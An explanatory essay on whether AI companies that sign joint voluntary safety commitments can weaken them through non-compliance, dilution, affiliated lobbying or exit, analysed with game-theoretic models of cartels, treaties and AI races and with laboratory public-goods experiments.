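# Whether members of a joint AI safety commitment with divergent interests can undermine it

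## What a joint safety commitment is and how a member can work against it

A joint safety commitment is a public promise that several AI companies make together about how they will develop, test and release their models, usually without legal force. Both the company and the executive who signs for it are signatories. Since 2023, the US, UK and South Korean governments have gathered such promises from companies that compete with one another and want different things from markets and lawmakers. A signatory may therefore have reasons to weaken a promise it has just made, and may be able to do so without openly breaking it.

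On 29 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Months earlier he and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). The fund opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and in October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Charlie Blaettler, who works for a rival political group, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation". OpenAI had already said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the Brockmans gave the money as private citizens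 and that no outside group speaks for the company.

Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the pledge has been undermined. The answer depends on what the companies originally promised.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Joint commitments are a form of industry self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, attributes their enforcement to reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. A self-regulating group can bind its own members, but not companies that stay out or people who download a model and modify it.

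The White House announced the first large AI pledge on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet, lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, starting with having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and sharing what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, require little that a company would not do anyway.

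*Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), available in full from Digital Watch, has a narrower scope than the headlines suggested. Promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the models released by then, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Much of the pledge therefore did not apply to products already on sale. The companies also intended the promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, when the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

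The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and four more had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each company mainly promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and say how it will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

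That promise is much firmer than anything in the 2023 text, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details if the harm from revealing commercially sensitive information would be out of proportion to the public benefit. The frameworks that followed have much in common, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests and how far their promised safeguards go.

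Neither pledge carries a sanction (a penalty such as expulsion, a fine or retaliation by the other members) for breaking it. Nor did the companies or governments appoint anyone to rule on whether a member had kept its word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the laboratories decide what safety means, judge themselves against their own standard and then interpret the result. The Seoul text mentions external evaluators, outside bodies that test a company's models or check its safeguards, but leaves their use to the company. When signing is this easy and improves a company's image, the companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to join, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

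The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body that operates alongside the pledges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Membership* page, members must show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and must fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

### Why the members want different things

Every signatory would suffer from an AI disaster, including the careful ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet that developer bears only part of the loss and keeps the whole gain from moving faster. Each developer is therefore tempted to free ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. This temptation would exist even if all the companies were identical.

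The members' interests differ considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to closed models, whose weights they don't release. They have to recover very large development costs, and both have been preparing to go public, so a rule that delays a release hurts them directly. A rule against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might help them by removing cheaper competitors.

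The same safety rule can burden a publisher of open-weight models, such as Mistral, far more than a company that keeps its weights private. Suppose a government required developers to be able to withdraw or repair a dangerous model after release. The company with private weights could comply by changing what runs on its own servers, but the open-weight publisher could not, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this point to argue on safety grounds against releasing very capable open weights.

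Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord, but its main business is selling chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that every additional model creates demand for them. Open weights also appeal to Nvidia because, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes, organisations running downloaded models on their own machines have no chips of their own design to use instead of Nvidia's, whereas Google and Amazon do. Nvidia trains some models, but a promise to test models carefully affects only a small part of its business, while a general slowdown in AI development would presumably affect all of it.

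Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have interests somewhere in between. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can earn money whether a customer runs an open model on their machines or pays for a closed one, but they lose business if the customer runs the open model on its own hardware. All three also have large stakes in closed models, their own or a partner's, so one company can have interests on both sides of the same proposed rule.

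An open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, offers a rough check on how well these interests predict what companies do. It urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and Tom's Hardware observed that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, remarked that the three most conspicuous absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. This fits the economic reading well, but Google and OpenAI signed within days. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, though Anthropic had not. Business models seem to predict who signs a popular statement first better than they predict who eventually signs it.

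An outsider also cannot tell from a company's position on open weights whether commercial interest or sincere belief is behind it. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated safety concern both favour caution, while Nvidia's commercial interest and its stated belief that openness improves security both favour open release.

### Four ways to erode a pledge

The simplest way for a member to work against a joint commitment is *non-compliance*, failing to do what the commitment says. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

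*Dilution* means weakening a commitment's requirements, when the parties draft it or when someone revises it. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, includes a rival clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model without comparable ones.

*Affiliated action* serves a signatory's interests but is carried out by a connected body or person, such as a political fund, a trade association, an investor, or an executive acting privately. The Brockmans' donation is an example under the broad definition because OpenAI stands to gain from lighter rules, whether or not it was involved in the gift. How close the connection is remains disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the head of a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC, who named OpenAI among the funders of his project. Both OpenAI and the super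 PAC deny this.

The remaining way to work against a commitment is *exit*. For example, a Frontier Model Forum member could leave as soon as its three years of promised funding ran out. Under the 2023 and 2024 pledges, a company has little reason to leave formally, because leaving makes news and it can stay in and revise its own framework instead.

Affiliated action is the hardest of these to address. An auditor with full access to a company could in principle detect non-compliance, and anyone can compare two versions of a published framework to see what changed. But a company can comply fully while its executives or investors fund a campaign against regulation, so an auditor would find no violation.

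### What "undermined" means

Three narrow tests are a more useful guide to whether a signatory has undermined a pledge than its critics' disapproval. An action can meet one test without meeting the others.

The *conduct test* is whether the member's own behaviour falls short of what it promised. It works only if the promise is precise enough to break. The Seoul text is easier to test than its predecessor, because a company either published a framework before the next summit or did not. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is almost impossible to break. The Accord was vague about auditors when the companies signed it, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to hire auditors by the end of the year. Outsiders will be able to check whether they do.

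The *contagion test* is whether other members relax their standards in response. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* holds that they have a market incentive to do so once one laboratory lowers its standards. Rival clauses set out this response in advance. OpenAI's version, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the company to rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, share information to support the claim, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". These conditions are real limits, but the last ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of its least careful capable competitor. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one bad release could lower the minimum for all of them. A general decline in standards is not enough to show contagion, because companies may all relax at once, without influencing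 one another, when a government changes course or their earlier fears look exaggerated.

The *shield test* is whether somebody uses the pledge to keep stronger rules away. In 2023 the White House presented its pledge as a step towards such rules, calling the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in the preamble. PBS reported them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments and said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. By contrast, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the Accord as formalising self-regulation as Washington's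 response to a series of AI safety failures.

This test is the hardest to apply because it depends on what lawmakers would have done without the pledge, which nobody can observe. Someone other than the signatories may also use the pledge to argue against regulation. A president who prefers light regulation can point to a pledge that its signatories meant as a beginning, and Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

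### Why opposing a law is not a breach

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 pledge contains a promise to support legislation. The remark about binding obligations is in the White House's preamble, not in any of the eight numbered promises. A company can therefore pay outsiders to attack its models, publish what they find, and still lobby against a bill that would require it to do both. It may have reasonable grounds for opposing the bill, which might specify a poor test, or fifty states might each require a different one.

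The clearest reason to resist the charge of breach is that Anthropic, also a signatory, has funded the other side of the same dispute. Much of the money in 2026 concerned pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future has advertised for a single national standard in place of state rules, while Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a group that opposes federal pre-emption. If lobbying on AI law broke a safety pledge, Anthropic's spending would be as suspect as Brockman's. To condemn only one of them, a critic has to argue that state laws protect the public better than a national standard would, or that the proposed national standard is a pretext for having none. Either may be true, but the text of a pledge doesn't establish it.

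Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, puts the responsibility on policymakers instead. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), he assumes that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and concludes that policymakers must prevent undue influence themselves. But he also says that regulators will always know less than the companies do, which weakens his argument. A lawmaker who cannot see inside a company may take its signature on a safety pledge as a reason not to intervene.

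So lobbying bears on the shield test even though it does not meet the conduct test. It counts most when a signatory or its affiliate cites the pledge as a reason not to legislate, or fights a bill that would only make the signatory's own promises compulsory. The second case could plausibly arise under the Accord, because its text, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), accepts that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That sentence creates no obligation, so a signatory could spend heavily to defeat such a law and still comply fully with the Accord.

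## What formal models say about when such commitments hold

Whether a pledge survives one signatory's campaign against safety laws depends on how the other members respond. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in cartels and environmental treaties, because their members also make promises that no court will enforce. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A model can show which conditions would sustain a pledge if companies behaved like its simplified players, but not whether companies do behave that way.

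### Keeping a promise under threat of retaliation

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two companies each decide whether to keep or break a safety pledge. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R. If both break it, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one breaks it, that company gets the highest payoff, T, because it can move faster than its careful rival, which gets the lowest. In a single round, each company does better by breaking the pledge whatever the other does, so both break it and get P, although both would have preferred R.

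Repetition can sustain the pledge, because a company that breaks it now may reduce its own later payoffs. Suppose every member follows a "grim trigger" strategy, keeping the pledge until somebody breaks it and then breaking it in every later round. Whether the pledge holds then depends on how much the companies care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round.

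A company that always keeps the pledge gets R in every round, and the whole stream is worth R/(1 − d). A company that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a company gains in the round when it cheats. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount it loses in each later round. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the economist Scott Barrett derived the same condition for countries that share a pollution problem. In one simple case, the threshold was one half, however many countries took part.

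With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, which is not demanding. If a round lasts a year, a company would have to discount the future at more than 100% a year for cheating to be the better choice.

If one member has more to gain from a breach, so that its T is 9 while R and P stay the same, its threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Members who all have a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the pledge if they all had T = 5, but a single member with T = 9 would break it, and under the grim trigger that ends cooperation for everybody. So the average member's incentives matter less than those of the member with the most to gain.

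Slow detection has a similar effect. If the others notice a breach only after two rounds, the cheater collects T twice before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes d² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71 for the ordinary member and from 0.75 to 0.87 for the member with T = 9.

### An action the pledge does not cover

In all of these calculations the members retaliate only against a breach. Affiliated action usually isn't one.

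This example and its numbers are invented. Six companies have a pledge. Each company's payoff is 3 a round while the pledge holds and 1 without it. A member can also take an action that the pledge doesn't forbid, such as a campaign that cites the pledge as proof that no law is necessary. This raises that member's payoff by 0.5 and lowers every other member's by 0.8. If the pledge collapses, the campaigns no longer have any effect and every company's payoff returns to 1.

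| Members taking the outside action | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

When two members act, the other four get 1.4, which is much less than before but still more than 1, so they stay. When three act, the remaining three get 0.6 and leave. Nobody has broken the pledge, so the grim trigger never applies.

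The pledge may also last a long time while benefiting its members less. A third member that ran a campaign would gain 0.5 for one round, and its payoff would then fall to 1 when the others left. By the earlier formula, it holds back if its discount factor is at least 0.56. Patient members could therefore stop at two campaigns. The combined payoff of the six would then be 11 instead of 18, but an auditor would still report full compliance in every round.

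Suppose instead that the pledge had counted the outside action as a breach. A member that took it would get 3.5 once and 1 afterwards, instead of 3 throughout, so any discount factor of 0.2 or more would deter it. The temptation in this example is weak, and the damage comes from the pledge's narrow scope. Widening the scope would be harder in practice, since the members would have to agree on what counts as an outside action and on who had taken one.

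Actions outside the pledge can also change the payoffs within it. A company might fear the pledge's collapse partly because lawmakers would then step in, which helps keep P low. A member whose lobbying removed that prospect would raise its own P, and so have less reason to keep its promise, even though it had not yet broken it. With T = 5 and R = 3, a rise in P from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

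### Whether the others would really punish a breach

A threat of permanent retaliation is hard to believe, because after a breach every member, including the injured ones, would do better by forgiving the offender and starting again. A company that expects forgiveness has little to fear from breaking its promise. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore looked for agreements that survive even when members can renegotiate. In his model, members follow a milder strategy called "getting even", retaliating only until the offender has kept the promise alone for as many rounds as it broke it.

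One of his numerical cases has six members, the same as the number of signatories to the White House Accord. Keeping the promise lowers a member's payoff by 10. Each member that keeps it adds 3 to the payoff of everyone who keeps it and 2 to the payoff of everyone who doesn't. If all six keep it, each gets (6 × 3) − 10 = 8. A lone cheat gets 5 × 2 = 10, so a member gains by cheating in the short run. To punish the cheat, the other five have to stop cooperating while it makes amends by keeping the promise, and each of them gets only 2 a round. They could return to 8 immediately by forgiving the cheat, so they probably would forgive it.

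In general, the threat is credible only if there are no more than (b + c)/m members, where c is the cost of keeping the promise, m is how much each keeper adds to other keepers' payoffs and b is how much it adds to the payoffs of those who break the promise. Here that is 12/3, so at most four members can sustain full cooperation. In Barrett's other cases, the limit ranges from two members to 150. He found that the limit falls as the gains from cooperation grow, because members then lose more by suspending cooperation as a punishment. If careful AI development is very valuable to all the companies, each has more reason to sign a pledge and less reason to punish a member that breaks it.

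Members can also leave or refuse to sign. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett calls an agreement stable when no signatory wants to withdraw and no outsider wants to join. His FAO report applies this to ten identical countries that can each reduce a shared pollutant. With no agreement, each gets 3,800. When two sign, each of them gets 4,000, but the other eight get 4,600 because they enjoy the cleaner environment without making the same cuts. A third country can join without loss. A fourth would get 5,600 if it signed and 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. The agreement settles at three members and captures about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

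In that model, the remaining signatories punish a departure by cutting pollution less. In a large group, one departure makes little difference to the others, so they have no reason to respond strongly. Barrett concluded that a treaty with very many signatories is unlikely to require much more than its members would have done without it. By this reasoning, the growing lists of signatories to the 2023 and Seoul pledges are weak evidence of restraint.

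He also argued that an agreement strong enough to stop members leaving will stop them cheating too, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. That holds for a country deciding how much to pollute, but less well for affiliated action, because a company that stays in a pledge can tell lawmakers that the industry is already policing itself. A company that has left would find this much harder, so a member that stays may do more damage than one that leaves.

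Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a sanction that worked. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against them. This entitled the European Union to retaliate, and it chose products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida mattered. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. The threat was credible because the EU had an interest in carrying it out and could target the United States alone, and because neither side considered leaving the WTO, whose members had trading benefits that outsiders could not count on. Barrett adds that the long delay before retaliation probably encouraged the breach.

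A company that broke the Seoul commitments would have no such market access to lose.

### When members cannot tell who cheated

The steel dispute was easy to judge because tariffs are public. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cartels whose members can't see one another's output. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each knows its own output and the market price, but a low price can mean either that another firm has overproduced or that demand is weak.

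The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods (a price war) and then resume the restricted output. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if the two effects balance. In equilibrium (a state in which no firm gains by changing only its own behaviour) no firm cheats, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they carry out the punishment anyway, since skipping it would remove the reason to restrict output in normal times. In an illustration based on estimates for American railways in the 1880s, the firms have about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks.

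Green and Porter list four conditions for this result. The industry is stable over time. Firms can vary only their output, so they can't punish a suspected cheat individually. Each firm knows its own output, and all other information is common to every firm. The signal firms watch is an unreliable guide to conduct. Green and Porter acknowledge that few industries meet these conditions, and how long real cartels last is a statistical question.

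AI companies face a similar problem with their internal safety work, because careless testing may have no visible result for years and a serious incident may happen even after careful testing. Members could copy the cartel and relax their safeguards for a while whenever incidents became frequent, and the threat of this might keep them careful. But unlike a price war, which benefits customers, a period of careless AI development would not benefit the public. Rival clauses are narrower triggers because they depend on a particular competitor's release.

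Unlike hidden output, much political spending is public. The other signatories could read about the Brockmans' donation in the news, but they had no agreed response to it.

### How the least willing member shapes the text

A company that expects to dislike a promise can weaken it before signing. The political scientist Arild Underdal described this in 1980 as the "law of the least ambitious program," which says that when a rule needs everyone's agreement, the parties will adopt only what the least enthusiastic one will accept. The argument assumes that the parties act rationally and that each cares only about its own payoff. Underdal later narrowed it to "pivotal" parties, those without whom the agreement can't work.

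A company with one of the most capable models is probably pivotal to a pledge to slow development, because the others would fear that it would overtake them. A chip maker such as Nvidia probably isn't pivotal to a pledge to test models, so its reluctance should matter less.

Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* why the law often fails. Many international bodies vote by majority, although members of the environmental agreements they cite still used unanimity or consensus 79% of the time. Other members can also compensate a reluctant party for agreeing, or isolate it. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious. Other members compensated its allies, and Britain gave way once it was isolated.

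For AI pledges, the most useful point from these models is that if members need unanimity to repeal a rule as well as to adopt it, the most enthusiastic member can block any attempt to weaken it. The Seoul commitments lack this protection, so a reluctant signatory can weaken its obligations during the drafting and again afterwards.

Renegotiation can have the same effect. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan insisted on generous accounting for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would join. According to Barrett, these concessions kept more countries in the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

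### Models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of AI competition. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

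If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. Divergent interests therefore make this race more dangerous, and companies with stakes in one another's success would presumably take fewer safety shortcuts.

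Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team case with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know their capabilities. Faster detection helps in the repeated game, but this race happens only once. A team that knows a rival is close can judge how much safety to sacrifice, and there is no later round in which anyone could punish it. The paper mentions agreements between teams only as a possibility.

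In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), The Anh Han and co-authors modelled pledges using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have been succeeding. They first showed that sanctions on all risk-taking can leave society worse off, which they call over-regulation. They then let developers choose between acting independently and signing a binding agreement to act safely, with either peers or an institution sanctioning signatories that broke it. The group's review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that such pledges produced high levels of the most beneficial behaviour in every region of the model.

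This is the most encouraging result for voluntary pledges, but it depends on signatories accepting the sanctions in advance, which the companies did not do in 2023 or 2024. According to the review, developers in these models can only be safe or unsafe, so the models cannot represent affiliated action.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine how well rivals can observe each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology that could end both their profits, and each decides when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of it slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, since each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When trust is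 moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Initial improvements in monitoring can then remove the good outcome, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop without it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a shared risk of disaster appears whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms are "pacing" when both advance only as fast as safety research. Provided the disaster risk isn't so high that a firm would stop racing on its own, the firms can pace permanently if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every stage. They sustain pacing through a grim trigger, the threat that both will race forever after any departure.

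The requirement applies to each firm separately. The arrangement fails if either firm expects to earn more from a race than from a slow and orderly market, however strongly the other firm supports it.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before release. During that time a firm can race unnoticed, and it keeps its lead afterwards. For example, suppose profits grow at rate 2 with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. If the disaster rate above the safety line is a constant 0.9, their formula allows a delay of up to about 0.61 time units. At a rate of 0.6, the longest workable delay falls to about 0.09. Below 0.5 no delay is short enough, and at 1 or above any delay works. The units are arbitrary, but the less dangerous the technology,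 the more quickly rivals must be able to check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an external evaluator working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

Other recent models concern governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two blocs and argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a bloc's chance of winning, which amounts to lowering T. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers the gap between the players. A leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If the same holds for companies, the weaker signatories of a pledge may need closer monitoring than the leaders.

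### Which assumptions fail for AI companies

Several of these models treat the members as identical. Barrett's ten countries are the same in every respect, and Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same level of enmity. AI companies differ in the respects that matter, as the contrast between sellers of closed models, publishers of open ones and chip makers shows. These differences make the calculated group sizes and thresholds less reliable for AI companies, but they support the more general finding that the member with the most to gain from a breach sets the limit.

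Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on the companies expecting further rounds. If they knew which round would be the last, each would cheat in it, because no later round would remain in which to punish them. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Modellers often avoid this by making the end uncertain. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for instance, uses a race in which unsafe development advances a company by 1.5 steps a round and safe development by 1. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round, and the 80% chance of continuing works much like a discount factor. A company that expects somebody to win decisively within two years would put that chance far lower. A company might therefore keep a pledge for years and drop it when winning seemed close.

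Retaliation is also harder in practice than the models assume. A company that responded to a careless rival by developing carelessly itself would put itself in danger, and competition law may restrict how far rivals can act together against one of them. Having only a few laboratories involved should help. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that violations are easier to observe in that case, but that each separate deal is still costly to set up and verify.

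In Barrett's work, a country is a single player that signs, acts and suffers the consequences. OpenAI, its president and the couple who gave to the super PAC are harder to treat as one player. Even if the members agreed that such spending deserved a response, they would have to decide whom to punish.

Finally, companies, unlike countries, have a higher authority that can enforce their promises. Barrett warned against applying his theory to firms without care, because firms that can legally cooperate can sign a contract that a court will enforce. AI companies that doubted one another's promises could sign such a contract, as far as competition law allows, and include affiliated action in it.

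## Laboratory experiments on groups that share a goal but not interests

The models don't show whether signatories would punish a breach when doing so would also hurt them. Economists have tested this by having volunteers play simplified versions of the problem for real money.

Most of these experiments build on the public goods game. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) uses a version in which four people receive 20 tokens each and decide privately how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor therefore gets back 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one person contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything,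 the free rider finishes with 44 and the others with 24.

Safety work by AI companies has a similar structure if each company pays for its own and everybody benefits from it.

### Punishing free riders at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter ran the game in Zurich in 1996 with 112 students, who earned about $32 on average. Every student played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten of a version with a second stage, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Heavier punishment cost progressively more. Players knew which round would be the last, and the experimenters shuffled the list of contributions each round so that nobody could build a reputation. Under these conditions, players who cared only about money would never punish,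 and they would not contribute either if they expected no one else to punish.

The students punished anyway, and contributions rose sharply. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment possible | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
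| New group each round, punishment possible | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Players mainly punished those who gave less than the rest of the group, and punished them more heavily the further they fell short. In groups that stayed together, players punished for holding tokens back gave more in the next round 89% of the time. Punishment was expensive, and at first it left groups poorer than they would have been without it. From the fourth round on, the groups that stayed together earned more than they would have without punishment, and by the last round they earned about 20% more.

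In a 1999 draft with the same title, Fehr and Gächter also reported that free riding made the contributors angry, and suggested that this anger makes the threat of punishment believable. That partly answers Barrett's worry that injured members would rather forgive a cheat than pay to punish it. A company's board may be less willing than an angry student to pay for a punishment that brings no return.

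Sanctions in Zurich were also unusually easy to target, because players saw every contribution exactly and could punish the offender alone. The cartel members in Green and Porter's model could do neither. Even so, some players punished people who had contributed more than average. Questionnaire answers suggested that some of this was revenge by free riders who had been punished or expected to be. A company that sanctioned a careless rival might face similar retaliation.

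### How one free rider affects the others

Without punishment, contributions nearly always decline. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which players began by giving 40% to 60% of their tokens, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

Contributions can fall even when few players are committed free riders. In the Zurich groups that stayed together, only 20% of players gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment, but average contributions still fell to 3.2 tokens. The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Fehr and Gächter cite an earlier experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr that showed this in groups of several players. In the game without punishment, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the members who were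 contributing and gives them a reason to cut back.

In a formal model by Ernst Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating at all when players cannot punish each other. When they can, a minority willing to punish can be enough to get everyone to cooperate fully. So one determined free rider in a pledge may matter less than whether any member will act against it.

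Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that contributions can also decline more slowly because many conditional cooperators want to contribute somewhat less than the others do. This alone is enough to drive contributions down. If every player gave 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that started at 10 tokens each would be down to about 1.3 by the tenth round, even with no outright free riders. Companies that each aimed to be almost as careful as their competitors could lower standards in the same way, and no auditor could tell which company had started it.

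Talking can slow the decline. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt about the group's prospects did better, because those inclined to contribute kept contributing even when the group had fallen behind. The genuine free riders ignored the messages.

### Whether promises without penalties change behaviour

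Pledges made before the game begins are a more formal kind of communication. Researchers have studied them mostly in games about climate change, in which the group has to prevent a disaster.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the basic design. Six people had €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version. At 90%, if everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20 for certain, whereas if no one paid, each kept an average of €4. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target at that risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in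 climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment. The players had no way to tell one another what they intended to give.

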